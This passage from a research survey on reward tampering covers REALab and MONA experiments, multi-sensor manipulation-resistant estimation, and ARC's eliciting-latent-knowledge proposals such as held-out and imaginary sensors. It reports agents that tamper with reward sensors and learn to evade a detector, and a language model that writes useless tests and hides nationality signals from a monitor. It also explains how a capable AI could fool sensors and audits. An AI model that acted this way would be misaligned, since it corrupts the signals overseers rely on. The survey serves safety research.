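Uesato and colleagues tested the method on Unlock Door with neural-network agents. They replaced the human supervisor with a network that had been trained on the task with a secure reward channel. This network rated actions by their expected future reward, with no added penalty for tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the agent's reading was ever off by more than 10.

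| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

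The agent with a secure channel gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough measure of accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient reached the same rate and earned nearly as much reward.

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval and maximising it one step at a time, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18% with a policy gradient. Decoupling reduced it further to 6%. Without decoupling, the approval agents mostly collected apples, but they grabbed a register if their route passed one. They didn't go looking for registers, because walking towards one earned no immediate reward.

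The tampering detector caught all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But the agent that trained with the penalty learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

These results are averages over two training runs per method in a single simulated task. The supervisor was also unusually good because it had learned from the true reward. Both REALab papers warn that one-step optimisation may protect less well against tampering when an agent's actions are more powerful. If a single action can instruct another program, the agent is always one step away from starting a long sequence of tampering.

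### MONA: short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop the one-step part of this approach. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They are concerned with plans in which several steps together earn a high reward that no single step would earn. At each step, the two kinds of training maximise:

ordinary reinforcement learning: immediate reward + expected later rewards

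MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval of the action

In MONA, the overseer judges the same action the agent takes, estimating how useful it will be without seeing its results. MONA prevents later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, so the agent gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. A causal influence diagram confirms this, but also shows that the agent can still gain by influencing its rating for the current step.

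The test environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera pointed along the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent receives an observed reward of 1 for each box it pushes in, and each step reduces the reward by 0.01. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second.

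An agent can block the camera with one box, push the other box into the hole unseen, then push in the first. If the honest route takes 6 steps and this one takes 20, the honest route earns an observed and an intended reward of 0.94 each, after step penalties. Blocking the camera earns an observed reward of 1.80 and an intended reward of −0.20.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the second box reinforces the earlier moves that blocked the camera, but under MONA it does not. The researchers based the overseer's approval on how much intended reward the ideal policy would collect from each position, so the overseer favoured moves towards the honest solution.

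The training data that Farquhar and colleagues released show a large difference for neural-network agents. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates:

| Training | Tampered to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA's success here is not surprising, because the overseer already knew the right policy. In a more demanding test, training began with an agent that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned this behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. MONA can therefore remove the behaviour as well as keep agents from discovering it.

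The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, and added random errors to the approval. Agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera more often. Agents that looked only one step ahead failed the task more often when the approval was less accurate. Even with large errors, agents performed well without tampering at some intermediate number of steps. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead, but a designer wouldn't normally know how many steps an unknown trick requires.

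### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA misses out on the reward for the second box, which nobody wanted it to collect, but it can also miss out on something valuable. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move.

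The size of the loss depends on the overseer. If approval equals the reward that an expert's policy would go on to collect, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, so its policy is optimal if the expert's is. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They advise against using it on the systems of 2025, because they expected developers to notice and fix those systems' tricks.

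MONA sometimes does better at the real task than ordinary reinforcement learning. In one programming experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not on how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write useless tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, it earned less observed reward but did better on tests it hadn't written.

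### When the overseer misses the purpose of a step

An overseer might approve a step without seeing what it makes possible. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer might think a box pushed in front of the camera is merely out of the way and give the move a high rating, which training would then reinforce. Once the box blocks the camera, the agent can collect a reward for each box without planning far ahead. MONA keeps those rewards from reinforcing the blocking, but it can't correct the overseer's mistake.

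Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't rule out multi-step tricks. An agent might stumble on the first step by accident, or might have learned to pursue such plans in earlier training. They argue that this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans, since few tricks are likely to have a first step that looks useful for some other reason.

Checking the outcome before approving a step can make the problem worse. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based only on the summary. In the data built for this experiment, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

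Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit. The model described English applicants, who were labeled for rejection in the data, more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh applicants. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. MONA stayed near 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The next experiment based approval on what a fixed copy of the model did with each summary. The copy decided on the loan, and the result became the summary's rating. Although the agent still optimised only one step at a time, the hidden signals came back because a slanted summary led the fixed copy to the rewarded decision.

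An overseer therefore has to approve a step because they understand how it helps, not because it turned out well. Delegating the forecast to experts can reintroduce the problem. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards each step accordingly, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

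MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns their answers. Designers have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge, which may be difficult if a very capable agent can do a great deal in one action.

### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

The Camera Dropbox overseer had access to the right policy, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Heath replaced this overseer with two simple classifiers trained on sampled moves. One estimated the probability that a move was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of the camera trick. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

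In Heath's best run with a learned overseer, the agent never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, or it might have learned to exploit errors in the classifiers. An agent that usually fails to get even one box into the hole has little opportunity to score twice, so the absence of tampering is only weak evidence that the learned overseer would prevent it.

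## Adding a second sensor

An overseer who watches through a single camera can judge only what that camera shows. With a second sensor, the overseer can compare the two sets of readings and, in some cases, work out both what happened and how much the agent distorted them.

### Solving for the truth and the manipulation

*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi et al., 2026) proves such a result for a market that pays landowners to store carbon in their soil. Buyers estimate the carbon from the light the soil reflects, and most models for this give higher estimates when the soil is drier. A landowner can therefore dry the site before the measurement and collect payment for carbon that isn't there. The instruments work properly and nobody edits their output, as with a picture taped over a lens.

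In the mathematical model, sensor i gives the reading

Yᵢ = θ + αᵢs + noise

Here θ is the true amount of carbon, s is the amount of manipulation, and αᵢ is how strongly sensor i responds to it. The buyers know each αᵢ from earlier calibration. Suppose α is 1 for one sensor and 0.5 for another, and they read 12 and 11. Ignoring noise,

12 = θ + s  
11 = θ + 0.5s

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1 = 0.5s, so s = 2 and θ = 10. A buyer who averaged the two readings would have paid for 11.5.

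Solving for θ in this way also removes the incentive to tamper. With these two sensors, the estimate of θ is 2Y₂ − Y₁, in which the manipulation cancels:

2(θ + 0.5s) − (θ + s) = θ

A landowner paid according to this estimate gains nothing, on average, by drying the soil. Adding a fine that rises with the estimate of s makes the landowner lose money by drying it. This method works even if every reading is false, as long as the sensors are wrong by different amounts, whereas Everitt and colleagues' robot, which compared reports from different rooms, needed most of the reports to be true.

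If both sensors have an α of 1, the method fails. Two readings of 12 could mean a true value of 10 with a manipulation of 2, or a true value of 12 with no manipulation. A payment rule that depends only on the readings must pay the same in both cases. If it never pays an honest landowner less for having more carbon, a landowner with 10 units can earn at least as much by faking 12 as by being honest. Song and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can deter manipulation if and only if the sensors' responses are not all equal. Ten identical cameras are no better than one against manipulation that affects them all equally. Each kind of manipulation adds another unknown, so k kinds require at least k + 1 sensors that respond in sufficiently different ways.

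Correcting for manipulation makes the estimate noisier. If each reading has an independent random error of typical size σ, the average of two honest readings has an error of about 0.7σ, while 2Y₂ − Y₁ has an error of about 2.2σ. If the second sensor's α is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the estimate becomes 10Y₂ − 9Y₁ and its error grows to about 13.5σ.

The same trade-off appeared with eight machine-learning models and 37,280 European soil samples. The models' measured responses to moisture ranged from 0.004 to 1. In a simulation based on these responses, the strongest manipulation led a standard weighted average to overstate the carbon by 57%, while the joint estimate of θ and s was 1.3% too low on average. On honest sites, however, the joint estimate's average error was 57%, compared with 24% for the weighted average. The moisture changes were also artificial, because no open dataset included measurements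 of the same soils wet and dry.

Drying the soil affects every sensor through a single physical event. Someone who can tamper with each sensor separately falls outside the guarantee, because each sensor then adds an unknown of its own:

Yᵢ = θ + sᵢ + noise

Two readings can't determine three unknowns. If the true value is 10 and a cheat adds 5 to each reading, both sensors read 15. The earlier formula then gives s = 0 and θ = 15, so the site looks honest.

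ARC's SmartVault is closer to this harder case because its AI can choose from a huge range of plans to guard the diamond. If the owners add a scale under the pedestal, the AI can put a picture in front of the camera and a stone on the scale. The owners can't measure in advance how each sensor will respond to a trick they haven't thought of.

### The predictor and the reporter

ARC would rather use what the AI already represents about the vault. In Christiano and colleagues' simplified picture, the model that forecasts the camera's footage, called the *predictor*, first computes what is happening in the vault and then generates the resulting video. The researchers add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the results of the first step to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. An evaluator can then use these answers as well as the video.

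People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and its plans are simple enough for people to follow. The AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways anyone would notice. People answer the questions, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The designers hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow.

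At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, the predictor might keep a record of what is at every point in space, while the owner only wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault. The direct translator would find the diamond in the record and check whether its position is inside the vault. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video and computes what a person would conclude from them.

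| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple plan stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind an obviously fake picture | A crude picture of the diamond | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind a perfect picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

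Only the first three rows can appear in the training data, because people would label the last one incorrectly. Training minimises

loss = Σ (penalty for each answer that differs from the human's answer)

Both reporters match the human's answer in every easy case, so both have a loss of zero, and adding more easy cases doesn't help. Which reporter training produces may depend on which is simpler or takes less computation. The human simulator could be both simpler and faster to compute if the predictor represents the world very differently from the way we do.

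Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 cases out of 10,000, a human simulator can reproduce all 10 mistakes, while a direct translator is penalised for answering those cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they see several plausible ways to make such mistakes very rare.

Another proposal is to collect harder cases from a person who operates the vault and tries to fool other people. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong, but the operator knows what happened and labels the case correctly. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 vulnerabilities, gets it right. That reporter would still fail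 on tricks that no person could understand.

*ELK prize results* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) reports on a contest for solutions to this problem. One proposal uses pairs of situations that produce the same video. If the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, a human simulator gives the same answer in both, while a direct translator gives different answers. The designers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter's answers could also vary without tracking the truth. The reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider compatible with the video, and answer accordingly.

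### What a counterexample has to show

A second sensor might separate the two reporters by helping people correctly label cases they would get wrong with the camera alone. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), Paul Christiano examines four strategies based on more sensors or further tests. Each would fail in at least one situation.

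These counterexamples come from a kind of game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would produce a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer even though the predictor represents the truth. The situation must be consistent but can be improbable. ARC works this way because it fears that a method that succeeds with human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

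Christiano claims only that the failures are possible and does not estimate their probability. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), which announced the contest, also leaves open whether such situations will arise in practice. A new proposal had to work even if all of ARC's pessimistic assumptions were true at once, including the assumption that some tampering leaves no trace that any later action could reveal. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. A prize meant that a proposal survived the existing counterexamples, and ARC's results describe new counterexamples to the prize-winning families of proposals.

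### Held-out sensors

A *held-out sensor* is an extra sensor whose readings the designers show to the people who answer the training questions but don't ask the model to predict. Suppose the scale under the pedestal is held out, and in one training case it reads zero while the camera shows a diamond. The people answer that the diamond is gone. A direct translator gives the same answer, but a reporter that simulates someone watching only the video answers that the diamond is still there and loses points.

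Christiano's worry is that training will find a better human simulator. Let A be the AI's actions, V the predicted video and M the predicted reading of the scale. The original human simulator computes

H(A, V) = what a person would conclude from the actions and the video

The improved one computes

H(A, V, M) = what a person would conclude from the actions, the video and the scale

The predictor may already represent everything needed to calculate M, even though the designers never asked for it. If the predictor represents the thief walking off with the diamond, it can calculate that the scale will read zero. The improved simulator then matches every human answer, as the direct translator does, and may not need much more computation than the original. When the AI later searches for plans, it gets the highest score for a plan that fools both the camera and the scale.

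The reporter doesn't have to know exactly which sensors exist. The AI might notice them or infer their positions from the owners' past behaviour. When in doubt, the reporter can predict what a likely sensor would read and imagine showing that reading to a person.

This objection depends on the AI predicting the second sensor well enough to fool it. That is easy to imagine with a scale in plain sight, but much harder with an instrument that the owners install secretly. John Maxwell, who won one of ARC's early prizes, proposed using a secret sensor to check whether some other method had worked. Maxwell also pointed out that the owners control the training data. If all the data dates from before they installed the sensor, a policy is unlikely to account for that particular sensor.

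A secret sensor loses its value as a check if the designers keep using it to test new designs. A comment on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* (2022) recommends shutting down the project if the sensor reveals tampering, because redesigning the system until it passes the check would select for systems that pass, whether or not they tamper. Suppose every design tampers and each has an independent 5% chance of fooling the sensor. If the designers try up to 20 designs and keep the first that passes, the chance that they end up keeping one that tampers is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

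Maxwell's other reply was to train an evaluator on both sensors and then replace the second sensor's live readings with a constant recording. A policy would then gain nothing by deceiving the second sensor.

### Sensors that nobody has installed

The designers could have the model predict the readings of thousands of sensors that don't exist, instead of hiding one real sensor. During training, they would place real sensors at random and teach the model to predict each one's readings from a description of it. For a camera, the description could be six numbers that give its position and the direction it faces. People judging a plan could then examine the predicted readings of many imaginary sensors, and a plan would have to produce misleading readings for all of them to escape notice.

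Every sensor in the training data really existed, however, so the data doesn't settle how the model should answer when one doesn't. It could learn either of two rules:

- Predict what a sensor that fits this description would read.
- Predict what the dataset contains, given that someone has entered this description.

The two rules make the same predictions whenever the sensor is real. If the model can detect that no such sensor exists, then under the second rule the description is evidence that something odd is happening, and the prediction could be almost anything. Christiano considers this natural behavior for a good predictor, since it never had to reason about an impossible situation during training.

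Even correct predictions might not expose the tampering. Christiano imagines an army of tiny machines that replace everything in the room with convincing fakes. If someone broke an egg to test whether it was real, the machines could reproduce the sound of the shell cracking and supply a yolk. In a more realistic case, the AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds. If the imaginary sensor had existed, the AI would have tampered with it too, so the correct prediction may be the false reading that the sensor would have given.

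In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an early prize-winner argued that both problems can be overcome. The designers could have a separate AI write instructions for building a sensor that doesn't exist, rather than describe the sensor. The model would then predict a world in which someone follows those instructions. The designers could also test each type of sensor beforehand in many ordinary situations.

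The prize-winner also thinks the range of possible sensors is large but finite. Sensors differ in the type, strength and wavelength of the signal they detect, and in the spacing and direction of their detectors. Some could combine an action with an observation, such as a bystander walking into the vault while a camera films what happens to them. A separate AI would look for readings likely to make a person reject the plan and explain them in fewer than five pages, so that a committee could check that it wasn't raising a false alarm. The prize-winner expects that some sensor as small as the tiny machines would detect them before they were all active.

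The building instructions deal fairly well with the first problem, because a sensor that someone builds in the predicted world is no longer impossible. But they don't stop an AI from finding that sensor and falsifying its readings. The reply about the tiny machines depends on some sensor working long enough to catch them, which seems likely but isn't guaranteed. Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. The prize-winner wants a specific example of tampering that no small set of advanced sensors could detect, while ARC expects the proposer to show that no such tampering is possible.

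### A sensor that announces tampering

Maxwell answered the same objections by proposing to edit the training data. A model trained on ordinary recordings learns that a sensor stops working when someone damages it. Maxwell wanted the model to imagine a sensor that can't be damaged and that gives a warning whenever anyone tries. Nobody has to build this sensor, because the designers can assemble its readings from recordings of ordinary ones:

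1. They put a microphone in the corner of the vault and start recording.
2. A robot arm moves next to the microphone.
3. The arm tampers with it so that it no longer picks up footsteps.
4. The designers replace it with a new microphone of the same type.
5. Someone walks underneath in full view of the camera.
6. The designers splice the sound together. They keep the original recording from before the tampering, insert a warning signal for as long as the tampering lasted, leave out the replacement, and finish with the new microphone's recording of the footsteps.
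7. They train the model to predict the spliced sound from the arm's movements and from the camera's footage, with the replacement cut out.

A model that treats the microphone as an ordinary one wrongly predicts silence after the tampering, when the spliced recording contains footsteps. The model also loses points if it doesn't predict the warning. Training therefore favours a model that predicts as if the microphone gave a warning of tampering and then worked normally again.

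Maxwell suggested similar recordings for sensors that nobody can build. For an imaginary X-ray sensor, a person shows the camera a nine of hearts and lays it face down on the table. The designers then write down the reading the sensor would have given. For an imaginary detector of microscopic robots, the designers make some, bring them near and write down that the detector beeps.

Christiano answered that the model might simply learn to predict the process that produced the recordings. In every edited recording, the warning appears when the arm tampers with the microphone. It also appears when the designers know that tampering has taken place, since they are the ones who insert it. A model can fit the data perfectly with either rule:

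| Situation | Warn when tampering occurs | Warn when the designers would know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the microphone | No warning | No warning |
| The arm tampers with it as planned | Warning | Warning |
| The AI tampers in a way nobody would recognise | Warning | No warning |

This is another form of the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. Christiano compares the detector of microscopic robots to the proposal to have a person operate the vault and label the results, because in both cases someone can provide the answer because they know what they did.

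Maxwell foresaw that the model might notice the editing. One precaution is to train a classifier to distinguish edited recordings from real ones, and to improve the edits until the classifier can't tell them apart. This could hide the splices, but the warnings would still coincide with the designers' knowledge in every example. Another precaution is to remove the model's knowledge of a real type of sensor, then test whether it can predict that sensor's readings from a description. Christiano doubts that designers could remove this knowledge from a capable model without harming its performance. For instance, a model that knows a lot about human civilisation will probably work out that people can build microphones.

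The edited recordings could still be useful. Tampering may be a simpler concept for a model than tampering that its designers know about, in which case the model could learn the intended rule. Christiano's answer shows that the data doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Experiments after the AI has acted

The owners can also add a sensor after the AI has carried out its plan. They could ask a second AI to design an experiment that would reveal anything wrong. The second AI might, for example, explain how to build an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty.

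The experiment fails if the first AI has also tampered with the equipment that would carry it out or record the result. The owners could try to prevent this by using the same cameras and motors that the AI uses, so that an AI that disabled them would lose its own ability to act. But Christiano points out that the AI could build new tools or copies of itself and stop relying on the original equipment. It could also alter a camera so that people see a harmless video in which the AI can still find the real information. And sometimes fooling the owners might be worth losing that ability to act.

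The second AI could also manufacture evidence. If the owners ask it for an experiment that makes the vault look suspicious, it can propose one that tampers with the camera and then point to the result. If it can do this whether or not the diamond is safe, the owners learn nothing from the result. Restricting the experiment to actions that people fully understand would prevent this, but human experimenters would then have to outwit a very capable AI on their own.

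The owners might instead count the steps needed to make something look wrong. If someone has already tampered with the camera, exposing the tampering should take fewer steps than staging it anew. The owners could then distrust any state from which a short experiment produces a suspicious result.

Christiano's counterexample supposes that the AI needs 10N + 100 steps to carry out tampering designed to take N steps to undo. Tampering that is visible at once (N = 0) would therefore take 100 steps. If the vault were untouched, an experiment would have to stage this kind of tampering.

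| State of the vault | Steps the AI spent tampering | Steps needed to make something look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly tampered with (N = 10) | 200 | 10 |
| Untouched | 0 | 100 |
| Heavily tampered with (N = 100) | 1,100 | 100 |
| Very heavily tampered with (N = 200) | 2,100 | 200 |

The test easily detects the slight tampering. At N = 100, it can't distinguish a heavily tampered vault from an untouched one. At N = 200, the most heavily tampered vault looks the safest of all, so an AI that selected plans by this test would have a reason to tamper more thoroughly.

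The last row also assumes that the AI's tampering hides any new evidence until someone undoes it. Otherwise, the owners could stage new, visible tampering in the heavily tampered vault in only 100 steps, the same number as in the untouched vault, and the two would tie. The formula is an invented example. If undoing tampering never took more than 100 steps, however much effort the AI spent, no tampered vault could look safer than an untouched one.

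### Covert tampering that resembles visible tampering

People may be able to recognise a covert plan by comparing it with a similar plan whose tampering is obvious. To make the camera show a false picture, the AI presumably has to specify the picture somewhere in its plan. If it specified a diamond floating in the air instead of one on a pedestal, almost all of its actions would be the same, but anyone could see that the image was false. The owners could therefore reject a plan if a slightly different version of it led to obvious tampering, even if they didn't understand how either version worked.

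The two plans might also begin the same way. In that case, the owners could interrupt the AI partway through and run an experiment before it disabled the equipment that would reveal the problem.

Both ideas fail if any small change to the covert plan prevents the tampering altogether. In an extreme example, the AI first computes a short code, called a hash, from the list of its next 50,000 actions. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the code. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have put an absurd picture on the screen, but with the device installed, the change stops the AI and no tampering occurs. The owners therefore find no close variation that visibly tampers, so they have nothing to compare the covert plan with.

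Plans could also be fragile for less contrived reasons. In a chaotic environment, a different action at step 17 might change what is possible at step 140, so the AI would have to prepare early for the exact method of tampering it intended to use later. The AI might then represent covert and visible tampering as similar in some abstract way, even though the movements looked completely different to a person.

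Many ordinary tricks aren't fragile. For example, if someone tapes a picture over a lens slightly too far to the left, the real room shows at the edge. Comparing plans could catch such tricks, but an AI that kept searching for plans that passed the comparison would be left with fragile tricks, if any existed.

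## Fixing the second sensor's input

If people use a held-out microphone to label training cases, the evaluator may learn to predict both the camera's readings and the microphone's. Christiano raised this worry about held-out sensors in the Alignment Research Center's list of counterexamples. Maxwell suggested a way to use the microphone's evidence without giving a policy a reason to fool it.

### How the fixed-input evaluator works

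Let A be the AI's actions, S1 the camera's footage and S2 the microphone's sound. The evaluator in Christiano's objection receives only A and S1 but infers the sound from them:

H1′(A, S1) = what a person would conclude from A, S1 and the predicted sound

A policy trained on H1′ has a reason to fool both sensors.

Maxwell's alternative has four steps:

1. The designers collect cases whose outcomes they know. In some of them, the microphone contradicts what the actions and the footage suggest, and the microphone is right.
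2. They train an evaluator, F2(A, S1, S2), on these cases. It can label every case correctly only if it makes good use of the microphone.
3. They take a recording in which nothing happens and define F1_only(A, S1) = F2(A, S1, uneventful recording).
4. They train the policy using F1_only as its reward.

F1_only is the fixed-input evaluator, in which S2 always indicates that nothing is happening near the microphone. Maxwell argues that a policy gets no extra reward for fooling the microphone, because the live sound never reaches F1_only. F2 should also not try to infer the sound, because it has learned to follow S2 about events near the microphone even when A and S1 indicate something else.

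Maxwell called the idea "half-baked" and acknowledged that such an odd arrangement might have unintended consequences. In the same discussion, Christiano answered Maxwell's comments about imaginary sensors, but nobody replied to this comment.

Maxwell also thought it made little difference whether F2 was closer to a human simulator or to a direct translator. That seems right for the microphone but not for the camera. If a picture were taped over the lens and the recording were quiet, a human simulator would still conclude that the diamond is safe. Designers who knew how to train a direct translator would already have solved the original problem and wouldn't need the recording.

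### What tampering earns

In this made-up example, honest guarding gets an average reward of 0.7 because thieves sometimes succeed. A plan that fools sensors gets 1 if everything the evaluator receives looks innocent and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 for each sensor it fools.

| Plan | Live microphone | Constant recording |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fool the camera only | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
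| Fool both sensors | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

With a live microphone, fooling only the camera earns no reward, and the best plan is to fool both sensors. An evaluator that accurately infers the sound gives the same result. With the recording, the best plan is to fool only the camera, and fooling the microphone too would waste 0.1. Maxwell's argument therefore holds in this example. However, the microphone no longer checks the camera, and the advantage of tampering over honest work grows from 0.1 to 0.2.

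Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how hard the microphone is to fool. If fooling it reduces the reward by c, fooling both sensors earns 0.9 − c, which is less than honest work earns when c is above 0.2. If c is 0.4, replacing the live microphone with a recording changes the best plan from honest guarding to fooling the camera. If c is 0.1, the policy tampers in either case, but with the recording it leaves the real microphone alone, so the designers can still hear the thief.

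The recording is therefore most useful when the second sensor is easy to fool. Designers may not know how easy that is, and it probably gets easier as the AI becomes more capable.

There is a simpler way to remove the incentive to fool the microphone, which is to leave it out of the evaluator and the labels altogether. John Wentworth takes this approach in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*. The planner chooses the actions A that maximise

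E[u(camera footage after the plan) | do(A), camera footage before the plan]

Here u scores the footage, and do(A) means that the AI carries out A. The held-out sensor doesn't appear in the formula, so fooling only the camera scores the same as fooling every sensor. If fooling the held-out sensor takes any resources that the planner could use to make the picture more convincing, the planner won't fool that sensor.

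Maxwell's version can improve on this only if F2 learns something from the microphone that remains useful once the sound becomes constant. For instance, it might learn that certain robot arm movements mean trouble whatever the camera shows. But if it learns this by associating the movements with a suspicious sound, the policy may again have an incentive to prevent that sound.

### Listening to the real microphone

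Designers who train a policy with F1_only can still listen to the live microphone afterwards. In the example, the policy fools only the camera, so the microphone picks up the thief's footsteps and the designers learn that the method has failed.

The policy might also fool the microphone by accident. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagines two ceiling cameras, one of which the designers hold out of the training signal. A screen placed well below the cameras fools both, although the planner had a reason to fool only one. Another commenter expects this problem to get worse as the designers add cameras to the training signal. With a grid of cameras to fool, the easiest trick may be a counterfeit diamond, which would fool the held-out cameras too. A held-out sensor of a different kind is safer, because fooling it is more likely to take separate work.

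A commenter on the same post argues that an audit gradually loses its value as designers reuse it to choose between designs. Each failed audit is evidence that training commonly produces tampering, so a later design that passes is more likely to have fooled the audit.

Suppose it is equally likely that 90% of designs tamper or that only 10% do, and that a tampering design passes the audit 5% of the time. If the first design passes, it has a 95% chance of being honest. If one design fails and the next passes, the passing design has an 81% chance of being honest. After three failures and a pass, the chance is 69%.

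These figures assume that the designers try unrelated designs. If they adjust the same system until it passes, the 5% will probably rise. If they penalise the policy whenever the microphone picks up a thief, the microphone affects the reward again. The policy's payoffs are then those in the live column of the table, except that the penalty arrives later.

### Teaching the evaluator to follow silence

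F2 has to learn when to follow the microphone, and the cases that teach it this can cause a new problem. Suppose its training set contains four kinds of case:

| Case | Camera | Microphone | Is the diamond safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond | Silence | Yes |
| Open theft | Thief taking the diamond | Footsteps | No |
| Theft behind a false picture | Diamond | Footsteps | No |
| Old film of a theft, shown to the camera in a quiet vault | Thief taking the diamond | Silence | Yes |

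The microphone alone gives the right answer in all four cases, so an evaluator could ignore the camera and still fit the data perfectly. Given a constant silent recording, that evaluator would output "yes" every time, and the policy would get the same reward whatever it did.

The designers could add cases in which the microphone isn't enough, such as a diamond that drops silently through a trapdoor in view of the camera. F2 would then have to use the camera as well. But if the AI does nothing while a real thief walks in and takes the diamond in plain view, F1_only still receives the same kind of input as it did for the old film, with footage of a theft, a silent recording and no action by the AI. If the inputs are identical, F1_only must again answer that the diamond is safe. The policy then earns the full reward for letting the thief in, without tampering with anything.

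Leaving out the old film avoids this failure. F2 could then learn to answer no whenever either sensor indicates a theft, and if the recording was silent, its answer would depend on the camera. However, no remaining case would teach F2 to base its answer on a silent recording when the actions and the footage suggest a noise. Another evaluator would fit the same data by answering no whenever A and S1 imply footsteps, whatever the recording contains. That evaluator in effect contains H1′, so a policy trained on it would again be rewarded for making the inferred sound innocent, even though the real microphone is disconnected.

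The same trade-off appears if the evaluator takes a weighted average of its evidence, with weight w on the microphone and 1 − w on everything else. With a silent recording, the difference in reward between a safe diamond and a stolen one is at most 1 − w. If w is 0.9, that difference is at most 0.1, so a policy that loses 0.2 in reward by guarding the diamond would score higher by doing nothing. Lowering w makes the camera matter more, but it also gives more weight to any guess F2 makes about the sound based on the other inputs.

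Designers could reduce the conflict by using the microphone only for events that the camera doesn't cover. Maxwell's wording suggests this, since F2 should trust S2 about what happens around S2. For example, the microphone might be in a corridor outside the camera's view. In one training case, the AI's movements suggest that it knocked over a crate there, but the microphone is silent and the crate is still standing. This teaches F2 to trust the microphone's silence about the corridor without teaching it to ignore a theft in front of the camera.

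The reward would then be calculated as if nothing ever happened in the corridor, so the policy would have no incentive to stop a thief there unless the camera later showed the loss. This also depends on F2 learning what it should and shouldn't infer from the microphone, which the training data may not make clear.

### Combinations that never occurred in training

A constant recording will sometimes contradict the other inputs in ways that F2 has never encountered. If the AI closes a door with a loud motor, the camera shows the door moving but the recording is silent. F2 could treat the door as closed, treat the footage as false, or treat the microphone as broken and infer the sound instead.

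*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes the same difficulty in a mobile game. The game's AI earns money by getting players to buy expensive weapons. It can match a new player against a skilled opponent who has an expensive mace, and the player then concludes that the mace is better than an equally good sword. To discourage this, the designers have the AI predict purchases using the player's original opinion of the weapons instead of the new one.

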